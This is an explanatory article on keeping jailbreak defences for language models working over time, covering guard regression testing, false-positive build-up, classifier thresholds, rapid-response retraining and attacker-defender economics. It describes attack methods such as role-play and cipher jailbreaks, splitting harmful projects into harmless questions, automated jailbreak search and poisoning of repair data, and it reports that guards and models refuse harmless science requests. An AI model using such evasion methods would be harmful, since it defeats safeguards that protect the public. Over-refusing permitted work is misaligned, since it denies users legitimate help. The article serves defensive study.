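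The need is greater when the provider replaces the whole model. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), four of nine successor models misbehaved more often than their predecessors in the same 40 scenarios. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that two types of automated attack succeeded 2.72% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1, although a newer attacker model wrote the prompts for the second test.

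*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that only 1.4% to 7.9% of attacks that worked on one generation of Google's Gemma models also worked on another. A new version could block nearly all the stored prompts and still be vulnerable to the same methods with different wording. Besides replaying those prompts, the developer should therefore run each attack method afresh against the new version, as Angioni and colleagues did with pictures.

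The suite should record results for individual prompts as well as averages, because new successes can offset new failures in an average. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one refusal is weak evidence that a jailbreak no longer works. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a single try will miss it 90% of the time, and ten tries will miss it 35% of the time.

The developer also has to choose which earlier version to compare a new guard with. Sangfor's limit applies only to the loss between one guard and the next, so small losses can build up. Measuring each guard's loss from the best earlier score on each attack would keep the total loss within the limit.

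## Do repeated fixes make a model refuse harmless requests?

A guard could pass every test in a regression suite by blocking more requests of every kind, so a developer also has to check how each fix affects harmless requests. Image researchers make a similar check by measuring clean accuracy, which is accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. It ended about three and a half points lower under the penalised method with sampled attacks on CIFAR-10.

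For an image classifier, an attacked picture of a ship and the original have the same correct label, so learning one doesn't conflict with learning the other. A guard, however, has to give opposite labels to texts that may be nearly alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from toxic components of snake venom, and live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they are meant to prevent. Questions from researchers doing such work can resemble an attacker's in topic, while a puzzle fan's messages in cipher resemble them in form. A guard's mistakes therefore fall mostly on particular groups of users.

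### Fifty small error rates

Suppose a provider receives a million harmless requests a day. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% blocks 1,000 of them. Now suppose the provider responds to each new jailbreak type by adding another filter, and blocks any request that at least one filter flags. If there are fifty filters and their errors are independent, the share of harmless requests blocked is

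$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 0.049$$

Together, the fifty filters would block 4.9% of harmless requests, or almost 49,000 a day. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would have at least one blocked on about one day in fifty with a single filter, and on almost two days in three with all fifty.

Fifty filters that each block 0.1% of harmless requests would together block 5% if their mistakes never overlapped, but only 0.1% if they all blocked the same requests. Real filters may share some of their mistakes, which would put the total between these two figures.

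The text-pattern filter in RapidResponseBench can accumulate errors in this way because it gains new patterns with every jailbreak. Checking each pattern against a fixed set of harmless prompts, as Peng and colleagues did, can miss small error rates. A filter that blocks 0.1% of harmless requests has a 14% chance of blocking none of 2,000 test prompts.

### One threshold for all the fixes

A single retrained classifier keeps false positives from accumulating because it learns all fifty jailbreak types but gives each request one score. After every update, the provider can reset the threshold to keep false positives at 0.1%. Peng and colleagues did this for their fine-tuned guard, and refusals rose only slightly. If the harmless prompts used to set the threshold represent real traffic, the classifier blocks about 1,000 harmless requests a day after the fiftieth fix, the same as after the first.

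Keeping the false-positive rate fixed can make the guard miss attacks it used to block. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and a role-play jailbreak scores 0.85, so the guard blocks it. The provider then trains the guard on ciphers, and harmless encoded messages start to score highly too. To keep false positives at 0.1%, the provider raises the threshold to 0.90. The role-play jailbreak still scores 0.85, so it now gets through.

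A false positive rate therefore means little without the detection rate at the same threshold. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after responding. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A 1% rate may be acceptable for choosing conversations to review, but a guard that blocked requests at that rate would stop 10,000 of every million harmless ones.

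In their 2025 work on Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues treated the choice of thresholds as a search with limits. They tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks, as long as false positives stayed within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points above the unguarded model's rate on WildChat conversations with several turns
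- at most 5% on single-turn WildChat requests
- at most 5 points above the unguarded model's rate on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful

At a fixed false positive rate, detection generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of varying the examples. A provider can therefore gain some of the extra protection by using more computation and data, without refusing more harmless requests.

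### Sangfor's data-balancing test

The mix of training examples also affects which mistakes a guard makes. Before each update, Sangfor's system runs the deployed guard eight times on every new training item. An item counts as hard if the guard gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 80% or less. The system keeps the hard items and adds some easy ones. It adds half as many easy items as hard ones for the category the guard handles better (harmful or harmless), and a quarter as many for the other.

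For gambling, the published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful items and 560 hard harmless ones. The system added 380 easy harmful items and 280 easy harmless ones, which lowered the harmful share from 73% to 69%.

Ming and colleagues tested this balance on gambling and role-play, where version 0 of the guard erred in opposite directions.

| Training data | Gambling: new items | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Role-play: new items | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked |
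|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0, before repair | None | 42.58% | 17.79% | None | 97.38% | 66.87% |
| Whole batch | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 4,000 | 97.62% | 1.40% |
| Hard items only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 1,674 | 89.37% | 3.11% |
| Reversed balance | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 2,368 | 95.32% | 1.40% |
| Sangfor's balance | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 2,235 | 97.70% | 1.71% |

With Sangfor's balance, the guard caught more attacks and blocked fewer harmless requests for both threats, role-play and gambling. On role-play, it wrongly blocked 11 of 643 harmless requests, down from 430. On gambling, it caught 353 of 357 harmful requests, up from 152, and wrongly blocked 6 of 399 harmless ones, down from 71.

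Training only on hard items gave worse results on every measure. Ming and colleagues explain that these items fall mostly on the side the old guard got wrong, so training on them alone skews the new guard. Easy items offset this skew and preserve what the guard already does well.

For gambling, reversing the balance meant adding more harmful examples, and the guard then blocked 32 harmless requests instead of six. For role-play, it meant adding more harmless examples, and the guard then missed 59 attacks instead of 29 but blocked slightly fewer harmless requests. In both cases, the extra examples made the guard more likely to predict their label.

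Training on the whole batch worked about as well as using Sangfor's balance. In the role-play test, the model trained on the whole batch blocked 9 harmless requests and the model trained on the balanced set blocked 11, a difference too small to matter. The main benefit of balancing is a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round. Ming and colleagues say that dropping the easy items lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points on both threats, but the loss for role-play is about five points when calculated from the detection and false positive rates. The published F1 score for that test, 89.37, is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the detection rate.

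The 66.87% was measured on harmless test cases that the guard had wrongly flagged in traffic, plus some difficult cases that staff wrote when there were too few, so it isn't the rate for all harmless role-play. The comparison starts from version 0, so earlier updates may account for a little of the improvement on role-play.

### Why harmless near-matches belong in the training data

If a guard's training data contained only harmful gambling requests and ordinary chat, the guard could separate them by blocking every mention of a casino. So when Sangfor adds a new content category, it makes all the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones and cover the same topic. In one pair, the harmful request is for the best staking system for a dice game, and the harmless one is for ways banks can detect illegal flows of money. Another pair consists of advice about a gas leak. The harmful advice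 is to turn on an extractor fan, which could ignite the gas, and the harmless advice is to open the windows and leave.

A harmless request can resemble a new jailbreak technique in form. For example, a user might ask the model to role-play a Roman fire chief who orders a crowd to leave a burning bathhouse calmly.

Near-matches are also easy to mislabel, and a wrong label would train the guard on the wrong boundary. Ming and colleagues found that a language model prompted in general terms to judge whether a text is harmful tends to give both members of a pair the same label. Sangfor's label check therefore uses two sets of instructions for each threat, one to find legitimate exceptions among items labelled harmful and one to find disguised harm among items labelled harmless.

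Six rounds of repair did not clearly increase over-refusal. On XSTest, a public test of exaggerated caution, the guard's F1 score rose from 79.7 for version 0 to 82.7 for version 6. F1 combines false alarms with missed harm, so we can't tell from it whether false alarms went up or down.

### Refusals by Anthropic's classifiers

The prototype that Sharma and colleagues opened to invited attackers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, they greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, made the training data more varied and reset the thresholds. This version, which covered chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Under the different set of rules used for the attack tests, the improved method had a false positive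 rate of about 1.74%.

The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compares four designs.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 150% | 8.85 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.78 | 0.036% |
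| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.05 | 0.050% |

The probe is a simple calculation on the language model's own internal activity, so it adds almost no computation. It checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to the larger classifier. The final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 would get the second check and 500 would be refused. A false alarm by the probe alone usually leads to some extra computation rather than a refusal.

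The final design used the least compute and was the hardest to break, although its jailbreak rate is based on a single discovered jailbreak. It refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. Anthropic compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the previous generation refused only 0.073% in the new comparison, so the new design accounts for little of the drop. The 0.05% also includes any requests that the system was right to refuse.

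### How Fable 5's false alarms rose and fell

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic accepted many more false alarms. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, and the figure includes justified triggers, so it isn't comparable with 0.05% of requests. If every session had 20 requests and triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

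A request that triggers the safeguard goes to a weaker Claude model, which usually does less damage than a refusal. A count of refusals would therefore miss harmless requests flagged by mistake.

Many of these false alarms were deliberate, because Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin: a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers tends to reach harmless material. Anthropic says the classifiers aren't meant to block incident response. But CSO reported that Rob T. Lee, research chief at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had routine incident-response work diverted to the weaker model in initial tests.

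The patch for the bypass that Amazon reported is the clearest case of a fix increasing false alarms. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

Making a safeguard visible can also cause it to block more harmless requests. Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions on some AI development work, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust means more false positives until the classifiers improve.

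Developers can reduce false alarms after launch. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it on new data. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. Anthropic says the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use biology, but doesn't give detection rates from before and after the change. In September, the system card for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, though Anthropic says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of its Opus 5 model.

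### What ordinary chat traffic hides

An overall false positive rate is an average over groups of users. If group g sends a share w_g of the harmless requests and the guard blocks a share r_g of them, the overall rate is

$$r=\sum_g w_g\,r_g$$

Suppose a guard blocks 500 of the million harmless requests a model receives each day, or 0.05%. If all 500 come from a group of toxicologists who together send 1,000 requests a day, the guard blocks half of their requests. A test on ordinary chat would barely show this problem.

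Anthropic's own tests show signs of models refusing harmless science requests. Sharma and colleagues report that the 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, but wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the easier chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, the rate was 1.50%. In the 2026 work, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the external classifiers did, even though the researchers had set both to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

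Other guards also do worse when harmless requests resemble harmful ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) subtracts the share of harmless requests a guard blocks from the share of harmful requests it blocks. For one text guard, the difference was 87 points with ordinary harmless requests and 22 with difficult ones. If the harmful requests were the same in both comparisons, the guard's false positive rate was 65 points higher on the difficult harmless requests. For another text guard, the difference fell only from 80 to 71 points, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

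*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the older public tests of over-refusal close to saturated across six models, so they no longer reveal much. The study recorded blocks by providers' classifiers separately from refusals by the models. This distinction matters because in June, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal by Fable 5 itself on prompts about its usage policy, wellbeing and bias, while the classifiers around the model were diverting most biology and chemistry requests.

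Models still refuse many harmless requests in newer, more specialised tests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that process audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of harmless requests. Refusals fell when the researchers also described the background in text, so the models were probably making poor use of the audio.

*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences.

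| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. Much of Sonnet's over-refusal was therefore unnecessary. Haiku refused no harmless sequences, but it refused no toxins either, so its perfect score on harmless sequences doesn't show that it can tell the two apart.

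A provider could set separate false positive limits for medicine, security and biology, and test them with questions from people who work in those fields. That would reveal errors that don't show up in the average, but it can't settle cases where a researcher and an attacker send the same words. Anthropic still diverts virology, toxicology and molecular design requests on Fable 5. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to some other Claude models with looser biology safeguards, so the decision depends partly on who is asking.

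## Can the defender keep up with attackers who respond to each fix?

Most users of a chat service never verify their identity, and an attacker among them can test each fix as soon as the provider releases it. The attacker tries prompts until one works, then uses it. The provider notices, trains and releases a fix, and the attacker starts looking for a way past it.

The provider of a closed model can record every prompt and answer, but doesn't know which users are attackers or what they have tried on other companies' models. An attacker knows which of their own prompts worked, and whatever other attackers publish. Each fix takes the provider staff time and computation, and may cause some false alarms. At Sangfor, a fix takes 16 to 24 hours once staff start work on the failure. The attacker also needs time and computation, and risks losing an account.

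Whether an attack is practical can depend on what happens when an attempt fails. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) compares two attackers. One wears patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system at the entrance to a secure building, where a security guard may arrest anyone the system rejects. The other uploads fake images from anonymous accounts until a detector accepts one as real. The second attacker can fail many times with almost no consequences and needs only one success, because that image can then spread widely. Jailbreaking a chat service is usually closer to the second case. The first attacker would also do much better if they could buy a copy of the face recognition system and test glasses at home. An attacker who can download a provider's guard model has the same advantage.

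### Why a fixed model loses

Goodfellow describes a very simple attack on an image classifier. The attacker shows it ordinary pictures until it gets one wrong, then shows it that picture again and again. If the classifier's normal error rate is r, finding a mistake takes 1/r tries on average. Over m tries, the error rate under attack is about

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

A CIFAR-10 classifier that gets 2% of pictures wrong makes its first mistake after about 50 tries. An attacker with 10,000 tries can then resubmit that same unaltered picture for the rest of them, so the classifier gets about 99.5% of the tries wrong. Keeping that figure down to 5% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 on ordinary pictures, which Goodfellow thinks is out of reach for many tasks. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it generally doesn't reduce mistakes on ordinary pictures and often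 increases them.

The attack is much weaker when the attacker needs one particular output out of a huge number, as in speech recognition. But a guard classifier has only two outputs, so any harmful prompt it misclassifies gives the attacker the output they need.

Adding randomness to the answers doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can look for an input that the model usually gets wrong and keep using it. Goodfellow concludes that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and that models should keep changing after release. His simplest example is a classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer if one is repeated, so the attacker gains nothing by reusing a mistake. He offers this only as a demonstration, since an attacker could change the input slightly or use a private copy of the model to collect thousands of different mistakes in advance. The classifier would also turn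 away honest users who submit the same input, such as two people asking a spam filter about the same email.

Rapid response is a slower version of this idea, in which the model changes after a successful attack instead of after every input. Suppose the provider removes each mistake once the attacker has used it ten times, and the error rate stays at 2%. The attacker then fails about 49 times for every ten successes, so 17% of attempts work instead of 99.5%. If the fix also blocks similar attacks and makes the next mistake ten times rarer, only 2% of attempts work.

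An earlier game-theoretic analysis, from 2014, considered how a contest between a generator of fake images and a detector would end. According to Goodfellow, with enough data and computation, the fakes would become statistically identical to real images, and the detector could do no better than chance. This is a Nash equilibrium: neither side could improve its result by changing strategy alone. A detector can still be useful before the contest reaches that point.

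A guard that checks a language model's answers has an advantage over a detector of fake images, because a jailbreak still has to produce a harmful answer even if the prompt looks ordinary, while a perfect fake leaves nothing to detect. The advantage shrinks when an attacker can split a harmful project into questions whose answers all look harmless.

Adaptive attackers have beaten many published defences for both image classifiers and language models. For image classifiers, the 2020 re-test of 49 defences followed years of similar failures. Goodfellow cites a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Defenders in these tests couldn't repair their defences after an attack, so the results show that one-time defences tend to fail but don't show how well a defender could do by making repairs.

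Some later experiments partly simulate attackers who respond to each fix. Dai and colleagues recalculated each altered picture after every update to their image classifier, but they fixed the order of the attack types in advance. Wang, Qin and colleagues ran two rounds between an attacking and a defending language model, but the attacker had learned its strategies from only ten papers, and a person might have found others.

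### What ten months of jailbreaks measure

The detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week kept up with ten months of jailbreaks, but the attackers in their *JailbreaksOverTime* dataset were not responding to its updates.

Most of the jailbreak use in the dataset is simulated. Piet and colleagues collected 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreak prompts. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random. About half the draws imitated novices, who were more likely to pick prompts with more votes, and the others imitated experienced users, who favoured prompts that were gaining votes quickly. These draws produced about three quarters of the jailbreaks, and the rest came from dated posts on other sites.

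A template entered the simulation only on the day its votes peaked, so the data leave out any earlier use by a few people. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't try to get around it. The dataset therefore measures drift, the gradual change in which jailbreaks people use, but not how quickly someone would have found a way past each weekly update.

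### When a detector can label its own training data

People labelled the first month of data. After that, each week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the next detector trained on all the labels so far. This worked as well as having people label everything, because jailbreaks changed so slowly that the previous week's detector was still nearly always right.

Self-training worked less well when the first detector had only one week of human labels. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.1% in the first row. The other rows use 0.3% because the self-trained detector that started with one week of labels couldn't reach 0.1%.

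| Human labels at the start | Retraining | No retraining | Detector's own labels | Human labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

When the detector started out weak and was updated infrequently, its own labels were almost useless for retraining, while human labels still worked well. A jailbreak that the detector misses is labeled harmless in the next training set, so the next detector learns to miss it too. Training only on the half of the data the detector was least sure about didn't help either. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector trained this way caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for one that was never retrained.

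Attackers who responded to every fix could cause the same problem by changing their methods faster than new attacks could be labeled. When the detector started with a full month of labels, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining in the last month of the data, but that reflects how slowly these jailbreaks changed.

### A monitor that looks at effects

Piet and colleagues built the separate monitor described earlier to detect attacks unlike anything in the training data. It puts ten other harmful requests into a suspicious prompt and checks the answers. Running ten extra requests for every prompt would cost too much, so the monitor examines a prompt only if an automated filter rates the original answer as harmful. One language model separates the jailbreak from the request inside it, correctly 95% of the time, and a small model answers the ten new requests.

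The monitor counts categories of harm to tell general jailbreaks from prompts written for a single purpose. A general jailbreak produces a different kind of harmful answer for each request, while a long story designed to get violent content tends to produce violent content whatever request someone inserts.

At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months because a new jailbreak has the same effect as an old one, even if the wording is different. Some false alarms came from harmless prompts with words such as "wound", and others from harmful requests that the small model answered without any jailbreak. Piet and colleagues suggest that the monitor should alert analysts, who could add what they find to the detector's training data, instead of retraining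 the detector automatically.

They also checked whether the monitor could catch what the weekly detector missed. Of those misses, 57% had produced harmful answers, and the monitor caught 75% of these. The percentages could come from as few as seven misses, four of them harmful, of which the monitor caught three. A test on two unfamiliar automated attacks gives better evidence that the monitor complements the detector, because there it caught more than five times as many successful prompts as the detector did.

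### How often is something open?

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how repair times add up. If new weaknesses appear at a rate of λ a day and each stays open for W days, the average number open at any moment is

$$N = \lambda W$$

If they also appear at random and independently, and the provider starts on each one at once, the share of time with at least one open is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda W}$$

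Sangfor's 15 threats in 61 days give a rate of about one every four days.

| Time each weakness stays open | Average number open | Time with at least one open |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.05 | 5% |
| 16 hours | 0.16 | 15% |
| 24 hours | 0.25 | 22% |
| 7 days and 16 hours | 1.9 | 85% |
| 8 days | 2.0 | 86% |

The last two rows add an assumed seven days for discovery, since Sangfor hasn't published how long discovery takes. They show that a provider can repair weaknesses quickly and still be exposed almost all the time. To have no open weaknesses 95% of the time at this arrival rate, a provider would need to discover and fix each one within about five hours.

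Some of these weaknesses are not jailbreaks. Three of the six Sangfor threats described in detail were topics the guard had never learned to block. The formula also treats the arrival rate as fixed, but if attackers look for a new jailbreak whenever an old one stops working, faster repairs will make new jailbreaks appear more often.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

For a single attacker who responds to every fix, the time needed to find the next jailbreak matters as much as the repair time. If each search takes S hours and each jailbreak then works for W hours, the attacker has a working jailbreak for a share of the time equal to

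$$\frac{W}{W+S}$$

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives some idea of S. The institute is a government body that tests leading models, often with their developers' help. It measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. They needed ten minutes for the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

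With a 16-hour repair window, an attacker who needs ten minutes for each search would have a working jailbreak 99% of the time. An attacker who needs seven hours would have one 70% of the time, or 96% if discovery adds a week to the window. To limit an attacker to 10% of the time, each search would have to take nine times as long as the window, or 144 hours for a 16-hour repair. This calculation is also only an illustration, and it assumes that the attacker works without breaks and that every search is equally hard. If each fix also blocks many related attacks, the search time S should grow from round to round. The extreme case would be the saturation that Wang, Ling and colleagues propose for image attacks.

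The 40-fold increase comes from one pair of systems and one heavily defended subject, so it doesn't measure the industry's rate of progress. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of its red team, which simulates attackers, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects.

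More recent tests support the same conclusion. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what was probably the same test and reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over several turns.

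### The price of a jailbreak

The cost of finding a jailbreak varies even more than the hours it takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran on four leading models in July 2026. An automated toolkit recombined parts of known jailbreaks and sent several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

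A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $58 if it covered every subject tested, and $24 if it covered only cybersecurity. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The toolkit also uses known techniques, whereas the UK institute's experts had to invent a new jailbreak for the better-defended system. A model could therefore do very well in FAR.AI's test and still fail against a skilled team within a day.

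The weaker models were vulnerable to known types of attack. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belonged to a class that other developers already defend against. An attacker blocked by one company can go to another, so one provider's fast repairs may do little to reduce total misuse if an equally capable model costs $58 to break.

### More computation on both sides

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examines what happens when both sides get more computation. In one experiment, the defender used adversarial training to protect language models that classify spam. The researchers then measured how much attack computation was needed to keep the attack success rate constant as the defender trained more. In simplified form, if the defender spends D and the attacker has to spend A, the relationship is

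$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

When s is 1, the attacker has to double spending each time the defender does. The researchers found that s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep up with a smaller proportional increase. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker could match a hundredfold increase in defence spending with a tenfold increase.

The trend across model sizes was more favourable to defenders. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, although they needed more computation. The researchers think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing. Needing fewer examples would be especially useful for rapid response, where examples are scarce at first. But spam classification is a narrow task, and the result doesn't show when defenders would gain the advantage for a guard on a large commercial service.

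Making a model larger without training it to resist attacks is less useful. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computation jailbreaks take, reports results consistent with earlier findings that size alone doesn't reliably improve robustness, while more computation predictably helps the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attacks, with the score accounting for about 10% of the variation. It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

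For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The company also reproduces jailbreaks that people report, puts a fix in place and tests it.

For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests against earlier jailbreaks and against automated attackers that change strategy during a conversation. The company kept these attackers out of the model's training. It also measured how often the model withstands every attempt when an attacker has n tries. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, that share is

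$$(1-p)^n$$

OpenAI doesn't give the numbers for jailbreaks in the text, but the model's resistance to prompt injections planted in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have had a 98% chance of at least one success before the improvement and a 19% chance after it. With 1,000 tries, the chance after the improvement would still be 88%. Even a defender who stops nearly every attempt therefore needs some limit on the number of attempts.

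### Raising the cost of each attempt

Goodfellow recommended limiting how many queries each user can make in 2019, reasoning that most legitimate users don't need many. The limits are meant to keep attackers from finding weaknesses faster than updates remove them. Account bans have a similar effect. Suppose one jailbreak attempt in 1,000 works and the provider bans an account after ten blocked attempts. Each account then has about a 1% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 100 accounts on average. This is a serious obstacle if each account requires a verified identity, but not if accounts are free and anonymous.

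Automatic rules can also ban innocent users. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day to a guard with a 0.05% false positive rate can expect three or four mistaken flags a year. If the errors were independent, a rule that banned people after three flags in a year would remove about 70% of such users. A provider can instead make the model more cautious with suspicious accounts. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

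Defenders can also use several safeguards. If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of getting past the model's own refusals and a 1% chance of getting past a guard, it has a one-in-10,000 chance of passing both, provided the two fail independently. Attackers look for cases where both fail together, so the real protection is usually weaker. For example, the UK institute warns that a capable model may understand a language or code that a smaller monitoring model doesn't. It still credits much of the recent progress in preventing biological misuse to added safeguards and greater efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

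Huang and colleagues showed that attackers can corrupt the training data of a rapid-response loop, so the repair process needs protection too. Human confirmation is one defence. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours on it before any training starts, and Goodfellow suggested having people supply correct labels when a model detects suspicious activity. But more careful review leaves each weakness open for longer. In the arrival model, adding a day of review to a 24-hour repair would raise the share of time with at least one open weakness from 22% to 39%.

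The UK institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so poorly protected models will probably gain the abilities that only the best-defended ones have now. Strong safeguards on today's leading models can delay that point and give governments and other defenders time to prepare. A provider can still gain this time even if attackers get past some of its fixes, as long as finding each new jailbreak takes a lot of time and resources.
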